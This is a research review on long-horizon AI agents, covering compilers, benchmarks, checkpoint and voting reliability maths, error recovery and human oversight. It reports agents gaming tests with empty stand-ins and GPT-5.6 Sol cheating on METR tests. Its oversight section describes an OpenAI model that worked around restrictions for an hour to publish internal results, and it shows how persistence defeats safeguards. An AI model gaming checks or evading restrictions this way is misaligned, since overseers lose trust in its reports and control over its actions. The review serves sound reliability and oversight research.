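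The project also shows that agents working in parallel can get stuck when they can't divide the work. They made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was a single large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They didn't get past this until Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could again work on a different bug.

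The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. Even with all its optimisations switched on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. It also relies on GCC for a small part of the Linux start-up code on one type of processor, because the agents' own version of that part was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

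Near the end of the project, new features often broke functions that already worked. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks, but he still lists such breakages among the project's limits. As in the benchmark of continuous development, fresh sessions could not prevent this damage, because each new agent inherited the code. The failure to produce a small enough start-up component may instead reflect a limit of the model's ability, as the threshold hypothesis would suggest. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile any large program.

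Gorman (2026) overstates the compiler's failure in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, writing that it and a web browser built by agents at the software company Cursor "didn't work". Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed when he reviewed the compiler's public source code, according to Willison (2026). But Carlini himself says it cannot yet replace a real compiler.

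Gorman argues more broadly that agents often declare success when their work is broken, and that the hidden errors then spread into later tasks. He recommends mutation testing, in which a developer deliberately adds faults to a program to see whether its tests detect them. He says this usually reveals a high risk of undetected faults, but gives no figures. Carlini shares part of the concern, warning that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

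### Successes that people publish

People are more likely to write about an agent that finished a project than about one that failed. Sumner set aside a week to try the translation and did not expect it to work. If he had given up after that week, he might never have described it publicly. Anthropic reports that individual developers there used agents to translate ten code packages in a month, some with hundreds of thousands of lines, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed.

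The number of failures matters because a time horizon is defined by a success rate. Ten published successes could come from 12 attempts, a success rate of 83%, or from 200 attempts, a rate of 5%, and readers who see only the successes can't tell which. A single success proves that agents can complete a project of that kind, which refutes the claim that errors always ruin long projects, but it is weak evidence that agents often complete them.

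Published accounts can also omit failures within a project. Sumner and Carlini are unusually open about the failures in theirs, but neither tells us how the agents would have done on their own. To estimate a success rate, researchers have to choose the tasks in advance, limit human help and report every attempt.

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research institute Epoch AI, does this for 25 programs. The agent must write its own version of an existing program, such as a compression tool or a bioinformatics toolkit. It can run the original any number of times and read its documentation, but cannot see its source code or use the internet. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output on every test, and hides about a third of the tests from the agent. When a run gets too long for the model's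 context window, the scaffold compresses the earlier material.

The clearest success is gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covers an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch calls the result near-perfect, but under its own rule the task does not count as solved.

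Rein (2026) announced the first results in April in *MirrorCode*. These are probably the forthcoming METR and Epoch results that Greenblatt cited to support his case. By July, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

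Memorisation may have helped, because the original programs are open source and the models had probably seen their code in training. But agents also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they did show signs of having memorised. The tasks are close to ideal for Greenblatt's method because agents can check anything the new program should do against the original, whereas most software projects have no such reference.

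Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. The gotree result falls within the range he gave for March, near its lower end. The Bun translation represents about three years of work on a measure like his, but it is a single success that an expert supervised closely.

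MirrorCode's July scores fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark's hardest programs would take a person months, so an agent with a horizon of several years should complete well over half of them. In September, Epoch still described the benchmark as not fully solved. But the benchmark strictly requires every test to pass, its scaffold is basic, and Opus 4.7 was no longer the strongest model by then. Even a perfect score would not confirm a horizon of decades, because the benchmark has no tasks that long. Greenblatt was right about the direction of progress, but no published success rate yet supports the upper part of his range.

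### Returns to longer runs

If agents got much worse as they worked, extra hours would add little to their results. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, measures what extra hours add on 134 tasks in fields such as software, scientific data analysis, mathematical proof and games. The tasks take people an average of 57 hours each. An agent works on each one for at least 12 hours and can submit its work repeatedly for a score or other feedback. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, for three of the five models tested.

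| Time worked | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 27.1 |
| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 31.0 |

All three kept improving, but more and more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. The ByteDance researchers fitted the average scores with the curve

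S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the highest score the agent would approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of points gained to points still available by 2^β. The curve fits the averages almost perfectly, and also fits smaller sets of tasks on which agents worked for 28 or 72 hours.

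The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, but single runs had long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one run, an agent spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point.

The scores also cannot show whether an agent's work got worse, because they record only the best result so far. An agent could break its program in the ninth hour and keep the score it earned in the eighth. The gains may have slowed because the agents performed worse the longer they worked, but they would also slow if agents made the easiest improvements first.

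One experiment compared continuous work with restarts on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so any harm from a long history was smaller than the benefit of keeping earlier work. Restarting discarded the agent's files as well as its context, so the result doesn't show that the old context itself was useful. A third group that kept the files but cleared the context would separate the two effects.

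In a more direct test of context length, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks and let it keep up to either 200,000 or one million tokens of history before the scaffold compressed it. The version with the longer history led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. This counts against the idea that a long context generally harms a modern agent, at least when the task provides plenty of feedback. The lead narrowed slightly, which could mean that the benefit shrinks with time, but the change is too small to be strong evidence.

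*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites related work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute reports evidence that agents do better at cyber tasks when they can use more computation, and it has studied how far agents get through simulated multi-step attacks. More computation lets an agent take more steps and retry more often, so these gains suggest that agents can use a longer run productively. They do not show whether each step becomes easier or harder.

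### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

EdgeBench, MirrorCode and the two Anthropic projects all depend on automatic checks, which can miss much of what makes a program useful. METR studied this problem in August 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an older model, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept as it was. Four had passed every test, but all four included too few tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do such tasks themselves.

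The sample is tiny, and both projects have higher standards than a small or temporary program would need. Newer models may also do better. But the gap between passing tests and being ready to use appeared on tasks of about an hour, so length did not cause it. The gap could cause more problems in a long project, because later work builds on code that nobody has reviewed. Greenblatt reports that the code from his two large projects was low quality, although he says he has since found ways to improve it.

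### Research projects that no test can settle

Research is a harder test of the threshold hypothesis because no program can tell an agent whether it has answered the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

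The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and solving every technical problem except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers fixed. Accumulating technical errors did not stop either project, although nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get caught in a loop of errors they could not fix.

Both papers nevertheless clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few ideas, rejected them on weak evidence and concluded that no such method would work. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

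The agents made their worst decisions early, before they had accumulated days of history, so poor judgement explains those decisions better than gradual degradation does. Some other failures are more consistent with degradation, such as ignoring explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write. But without a shorter run for comparison, we cannot tell whether the agents would have followed those rules better on a smaller project.

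Feedback did not fix the research as it had fixed the Bun translation. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the weaknesses that human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better studies. A failing software test usually identifies a specific wrong output, and the agent can change the code until the test passes. But resolving a reviewer's objection that the examples are hand-picked requires a different experiment. Greenblatt makes the same distinction when he limits his claim to work that agents can improve in small steps.

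Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers had already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The team therefore released the reviews, and as much of the agents' work as it could without exposing the unpublished paper, so that other experts can judge. It also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and found nearly all the same failures.

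## What the evidence implies for error correction

Failing tests showed the agents that translated Bun what to repair, while the agents that wrote research papers had only general objections from reviewers. Checks let an agent complete much longer tasks at the same accuracy per step. How much longer depends on how many errors the checks catch and whether a second attempt is likely to go better than the first.

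### What a checkpoint is worth

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. Without checks, the agent succeeds in 37% of runs. Now suppose the task is divided into ten segments of ten steps, with the state saved at the start of each. A verifier checks each finished segment. If it rejects the work, the agent returns to the saved state and retries the segment once.

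The agent gets a segment right on the first attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. With a perfect verifier and one retry, the probability rises to

1 − (1 − 0.904)² = 99.1%

and the chance of getting all ten segments right is 91%. The agent repeats about one segment in ten, so the extra work is only about 10%.

If the verifier misses a fifth of bad segments, each segment succeeds with probability 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.8 × 0.904, and the chance of completing the task falls to 76%.

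These figures assume that the verifier never rejects good work and that the agent can fully restore the saved state. Most importantly, they assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, whatever caused the failure. The last row of the table instead assumes that half of the failed segments are certain to fail again.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
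| No checks | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| Perfect verifier, one retry | 91% | 40% | About 750 steps |
| Verifier misses a fifth of bad segments, one retry | 76% | 7% | About 260 steps |
| Perfect verifier, one retry, half of failures recur | 58% | 0.5% | About 130 steps |

Success still falls exponentially in every row, but at very different rates. With a perfect verifier and independent retries, a second retry would raise the 100-step success rate to 99%. But even unlimited retries would raise it to only 81% if the verifier misses a fifth of bad segments, and to only 61% if half of failures recur.

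### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to its extreme with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more disks.

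MAKER first divides the task into the smallest possible pieces, so that each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model must return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the context doesn't grow.

The system then takes several independent answers for each move, and accepts one when it has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the vote gives the right answer with probability

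P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of getting the whole puzzle right, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. At 99% accuracy per answer, a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

The small pieces are essential because answers count as votes for the same result only if they match exactly. If each call covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any answers would be entirely right, and the formula implies that the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

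Before counting votes, MAKER also rejects any answer that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread the position, decided that three moves were legal when the strategy allowed only one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. The filter helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

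MAKER got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of three votes. According to *Ingest*, a summary of the paper, the run cost about $3,500, which works out to about a third of a cent per move. Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, says small models without written reasoning gave the most reliability per dollar.

Voting helped only slightly in the running-total experiment, where the models seemed to repeat many of their errors when given the same context. MAKER's errors were much less correlated. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 votes, because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg.

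Voting cannot fix a step that a model usually gets wrong. *LEAD* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses more context when answers disagree. It returns to several recent states, has the model continue from each one through the disputed step and beyond, and finds the most common version of that step. Because the votes come from different starting points, shared errors could be less likely.

The puzzle is a very favourable case for this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. A few lines of text describe the puzzle's complete state, every step is about equally hard, and a program can tell whether two answers match. A programmer could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. In a database migration, by contrast, someone has to work out what the steps are, and two good designs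 may have no text in common.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not the ability to find a strategy. In a preliminary experiment, models also had to choose how to divide up a multiplication. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six. This is a step towards general use, but multiplication also has known procedures and exact answers.

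### Matching the remedy to the cause

Tests, retries and voting work well against random slips. But much of the failure in METR's suite did not look random, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If a model lacks a skill, another attempt is unlikely to help, and it needs better training, a tool or a person who has the skill.

Training can also target recovery from errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to fix their own mistakes. These models did better on hard reasoning problems than models trained only on successful answers, and they kept improving with more data when the other method struggled. This evidence is about written reasoning, where a model can abandon a wrong approach without having to undo any real-world actions.

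When earlier work has made later steps harder, the remedy depends on where the damage is. A fresh context can remove damage in the context, as in the running-total experiment, but not damage in the files, which is why starting a new conversation did not help the agents working through chains of bugs. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that cleaning up the record while the damage remains can even hurt performance. This may be because the agent loses the information it needs to find the fault.

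Several recent systems therefore restore the environment as well. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that an agent can revise its decision in the context and still be stuck with the changes it has already made to the environment. AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the environment together, so they match when the agent returns to an earlier point. The agent keeps information from the failed attempt, which could make a retry better than a first attempt.

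A system that can return to a checkpoint still has to decide when to go back, how far, and what to remember. Going back too early cuts off good work, while waiting lets the damage spread. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) reports that a system that makes these choices raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. That gain is useful but far smaller than the rise from 37% to 91% in the checkpoint calculation, where a perfect verifier decides when to go back and how far.

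Returning to a saved state also does little good if the agent then follows the same bad plan. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* that replacing one plausible action with another rarely helps when a prerequisite is missing. Their agent keeps an explicit stack of goals, so it can drop a failed subgoal and return to the goal above it.

### Whether agents notice and undo their mistakes

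Many of these remedies depend on detecting the error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents can detect their own errors. They collected 129 errors agents made while using simulated apps and handling customer requests, and saved the state immediately after each one. Most of these errors produce no warning. For example, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the software reports success.

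Twelve models then continued from the saved states, although GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol ran in only two of the three environments. Each model faced each error with four levels of help. The table shows how often the models corrected the error in the 1,437 runs at each level.

| Help given | Runs in which the model corrected the error |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
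| Location of the wrong action | 33 |
| Description of the error and a repair plan | 151 |

Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent also finishes the task without doing other damage. In customer service tasks, the agent must also tell the customer about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, recovering completely 16% of the time unaided and 27% of the time with a plan.

These rates include errors that may be impossible to fix. The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. GPT-6.1 Sol faced 37 of the errors with a known fix and recovered from 54% of them when it had a plan.

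The averages may also understate what current agents can do, because ten of the models are openly available and many of those are small. In most runs, the model also had to continue from another model's history. In customer service runs without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error 74% of the time, while no other model did so more than 6% of the time.

Agents correct errors better when something visibly goes wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They struggled when no error message prompted them. For example, some agents completed a farming cycle but never cooked more than one basic kind of meal. This fits the results from Python chains, where a failing test gave the agent a reason to look again.

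Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) counted cases in which a model abandoned a wrong line of reasoning and reached the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, 76% of these corrections followed an explicit contradiction or failed check. In the other 24%, the model doubted an earlier step without any such sign. Ordinary models almost never did this.

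Researchers disagree about whether noticing errors is the main difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes that it is, based on four small open models, and recommends leaving detection to an external monitor. But those models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known. In *SecondChance*, telling agents the location of the error made almost no difference. A monitor that only flags errors may therefore achieve little unless the agent, or someone else, can work out how to fix them.

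Some errors cannot be fixed once they are made. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 runs state by state to find out when a fix became impossible. In nine runs, it became impossible as soon as the error occurred, while in 14 a fix was still possible at the end. The errors in those nine runs correspond to the irreversible slips in the two-state model, and only a check before the action could have prevented them.

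### Which controls would have reached the errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines which kinds of control would have caught the errors behind real failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, find the earliest error that led to each failure, and judge which controls could have detected it and reached the damage. More than one control could count for the same run.

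| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A goal, scope and success criteria fixed before work starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a run that is getting nowhere | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
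| Tests | 21% |

The judge comes first because the agents often already had the evidence they needed to catch the error. In 68 runs, they saw or wrote something before the failure that contradicted the error, but they acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Errors also entered early, typically 18% of the way through a run in the larger of the two collections the team studied. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

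The researchers chose only failed runs, and in each one looked for an error that survived to the end. No response in these runs fully removed that error, but this is weak evidence of how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample excludes runs in which agents repaired their errors and succeeded. Agents also repaired earlier errors in some of the failed runs.

The percentages are also a language model's judgements of what each control could have done, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The researchers have not yet compared these judgements with those of human reviewers. A judge that would catch 74% of failures might also reject a lot of good work, which cannot be measured from a sample of failures. Most of the tasks were research questions, for which tests are harder to write than for software, so tests could rank much higher for coding agents.

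### Handing work to a fresh agent

The declining hazard rate in METR's data seems to be a reason not to divide a long task among several agents. If an agent is most likely to fail at the start, each new agent brings back that high initial risk. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a Weibull shape parameter k of 0.6 completes a ten-hour task half the time and a one-hour task 84% of the time. Ten such agents that each do one hour would all succeed only about 18% of the time (0.84¹⁰).

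This calculation uses a difference between tasks to infer a change within a run. The 84% is the success rate on separate one-hour tasks. The curve does not show how likely an agent is to fail in the first hour of a ten-hour task, or how well a fresh agent would do if it took over for the tenth hour.

The benchmark with half easy and half hard tasks shows the mistake. One agent completes 57% of its 100-step tasks. Ten fresh agents doing ten steps each, with no information lost at the handovers, would also complete 57%, because each step is as hard for a new agent as for an old one. But raising the average success rate on ten-step tasks, 91%, to the tenth power gives 38%. This estimate is too low only because it averages over easy and hard tasks before multiplying.

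Handing a task over does harm if the agent has learned something that is missing from its notes, but helps if its context has become harmful. There is evidence of both effects. Seeing only recent turns helped Gemma3 12B keep a running total, whereas GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug in a chain more often when it kept its history.

A tester could check whether the work itself becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on by pausing agents at the same stage of the same task and replacing some of them with new ones that receive the same files and notes. If the original agents then did better than the replacements, a handover would hurt performance in a way that the notes do not prevent.

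### When the check is weak

A weak verifier does the most harm on tasks the agent usually fails. Suppose it passes all good work and 20% of bad work, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. If 90% of the agent's attempts are good, 98% of the accepted work is good. If only 10% are good, that share falls to 36%. Retrying can therefore lead an agent to return bad work as finished when it would otherwise have reported a failure.

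An agent may do worse than this if it tries to pass the check instead of doing the task, as the agents on the Bun project did with their empty stand-ins and GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests. Its bad attempts then pass more often than they would by chance, and each extra attempt is another opportunity to find a gap in the test.

Checks can also miss damage that the agent did not try to hide. In one *SecondChance* environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. Similarly, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests or leaked training data account for a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark of real software repairs.

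Models often judge finished work poorly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which producing several attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents could not identify which attempt had succeeded. But external checks can make a large difference. On a benchmark of travel plans with many simultaneous constraints, reasoning models succeeded about 10% of the time, while the best combination of these models with formal verifiers and critics succeeded about 65% of the time.

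Adding another verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the checkpoint calculation, two verifiers that each independently miss 20% of bad segments would together miss 4%. The agent would then complete 88% of the 100-step tasks instead of 76%. If both verifiers miss the same segments, the figure stays at 76%. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when an agent writes its own tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests.

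## What the evidence implies for oversight

Because automatic checks can fail, people still have to decide which tasks to hand over, when to look at the work and when to stop a run. The two hypotheses lead to different advice because each implies that the risk lies in a different place.

### What each hypothesis asks of a supervisor

If an agent's work degrades during a run, later steps carry more risk. Suppose the slip rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% per step over 100 steps. The agent then makes two slips on average, with about 62% of them in the second half. A reviewer with time to read only half of the work would find more slips in that half. Limiting run length would also reduce slips. Two runs of 50 steps, each with a fresh context, would produce 1.5 slips on average, as long as the rise in slip rate comes from the context and not from damaged files.

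In this example, a supervisor finds more errors by reviewing late, but the decisive error typically came early in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. When a project's later steps depend heavily on earlier ones, a supervisor may do better to review the plan first, even if the agent makes more errors later.

Degradation would also limit what an agent can achieve without supervision. An agent that loses track of its purpose after a day cannot finish a month-long project, whether useful or harmful. Supervisors would then have less reason to fear long, elaborate misbehaviour, although a confused agent can still delete a database in a single step.

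If capability is a threshold, the most important decision is whether the agent has mastered this kind of task, and someone has to make it before the run. A time limit would add little protection when the agent is competent, and it wouldn't make up for a lack of competence. People would therefore test agents carefully on each kind of task and then let them work for longer.

Failures would become rarer but larger. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 hours of work a week. If the work consists of one-hour tasks and 10% fail, the company loses 100 hours a week in small pieces that are easy to redo. If it consists of 100-hour tasks and 5% fail, the company loses only 50 hours a week on average, but it loses them 100 at a time, about once every two weeks. More than a third of two-week periods would pass without a failure, which could tempt a manager to stop checking. Review would also become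 the scarce resource, because agents can produce work faster than people can read it.

If an agent's error rate stays constant throughout a task, evenly spaced checks would make sense. Shorter runs would then limit how much work one error can spoil, but they would not lower the error rate.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

A supervisor needs to know more than an agent's average success rate to judge whether it has mastered a kind of task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at 100 tasks. The consistent agent always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task. If both agents attempted every task five times, the consistent agent would succeed every time on 80 tasks and the erratic agent on only about 33. A supervisor can find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and give them to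 someone else, but has to check everything the erratic agent does.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures to make such differences visible. They group the measures into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
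- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in data formats.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The value for each task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The consistent agent in the example averages 1 over all tasks, and the erratic agent averages 0.36.

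The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks for a general assistant. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed a check for grading errors. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions and with tools that failed 20% of the time.

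Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

The results on predictability matter most if reviewers can check only some of an agent's work. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still don't help a reviewer decide which results to check. To be useful for this, the agent has to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Models generally got better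 at this in customer service but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones got worse.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. In customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The low consistency seems to conflict with the API tests, in which leading models passed all five attempts almost as often as a single one. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64. GAIA's tasks are also more open-ended. The scores are imprecise too, because with five attempts per task, an agent with an even chance of success would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

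The study doesn't show that longer work makes agents less reliable, because neither benchmark has tasks that last for days. As GAIA's tasks got harder, consistency rose for some models and fell for others.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that the required reliability depend on how independently the agent works. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

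### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people supervised agents between late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code usually worked alone only briefly, with a median of about 45 seconds between starting and stopping. The 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed. These figures do not measure how long whole jobs took, because one job can include many stops.

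As people gained experience with the agent, they became less likely to approve each step but interrupted it more often. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product asks for approval by default, so part of the change in approvals may just reflect users changing that setting.

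People were involved in 87% of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. If that pattern continues, the longest and hardest tasks will get the least human attention per action.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent knows it is uncertain, but it will not ask about an error it has not noticed. The figures cover what supervisors did but not how many errors they missed, so they cannot show whether the new style of supervision works better.

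Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action. The company sells the agent and so has an interest in lighter rules, but the argument is reasonable for long runs. Only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would contain about four irreversible ones. Taking ten seconds to approve each of the 500 would require 83 minutes, nearly all of it spent on actions that someone could undo. Reviewing the four irreversible actions for five minutes each would take 20 minutes.

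The actual share of irreversible actions varies between tasks, and someone has to identify these actions in advance. But the two-state model also suggests concentrating oversight on them, because success on long tasks depends mostly on avoiding errors that nobody can repair.

### Steady pursuit of a goal is not safety

People usually want an agent to pursue a goal within limits. An agent can keep pursuing the goal for days while forgetting the limits or working around them, so staying on goal doesn't make it safe.

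An agent's persistence can weaken a safeguard. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success. An agent that gives up after three attempts has a 3% chance of getting past it, while one that makes up to 200 attempts has an 87% chance. The same compounding formula applies, but here the safeguard, rather than the agent, has to succeed at every step.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of persistence in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but the task's general instructions called for publishing them. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions and then published the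 results.

OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training reduced the problem. It gives no figures, but the finding supports the degradation hypothesis for one part of an agent's behaviour. An agent could therefore become less reliable at staying within its limits while pursuing the task just as persistently. That is more dangerous than a general decline, which would also make the agent less able to cause harm.

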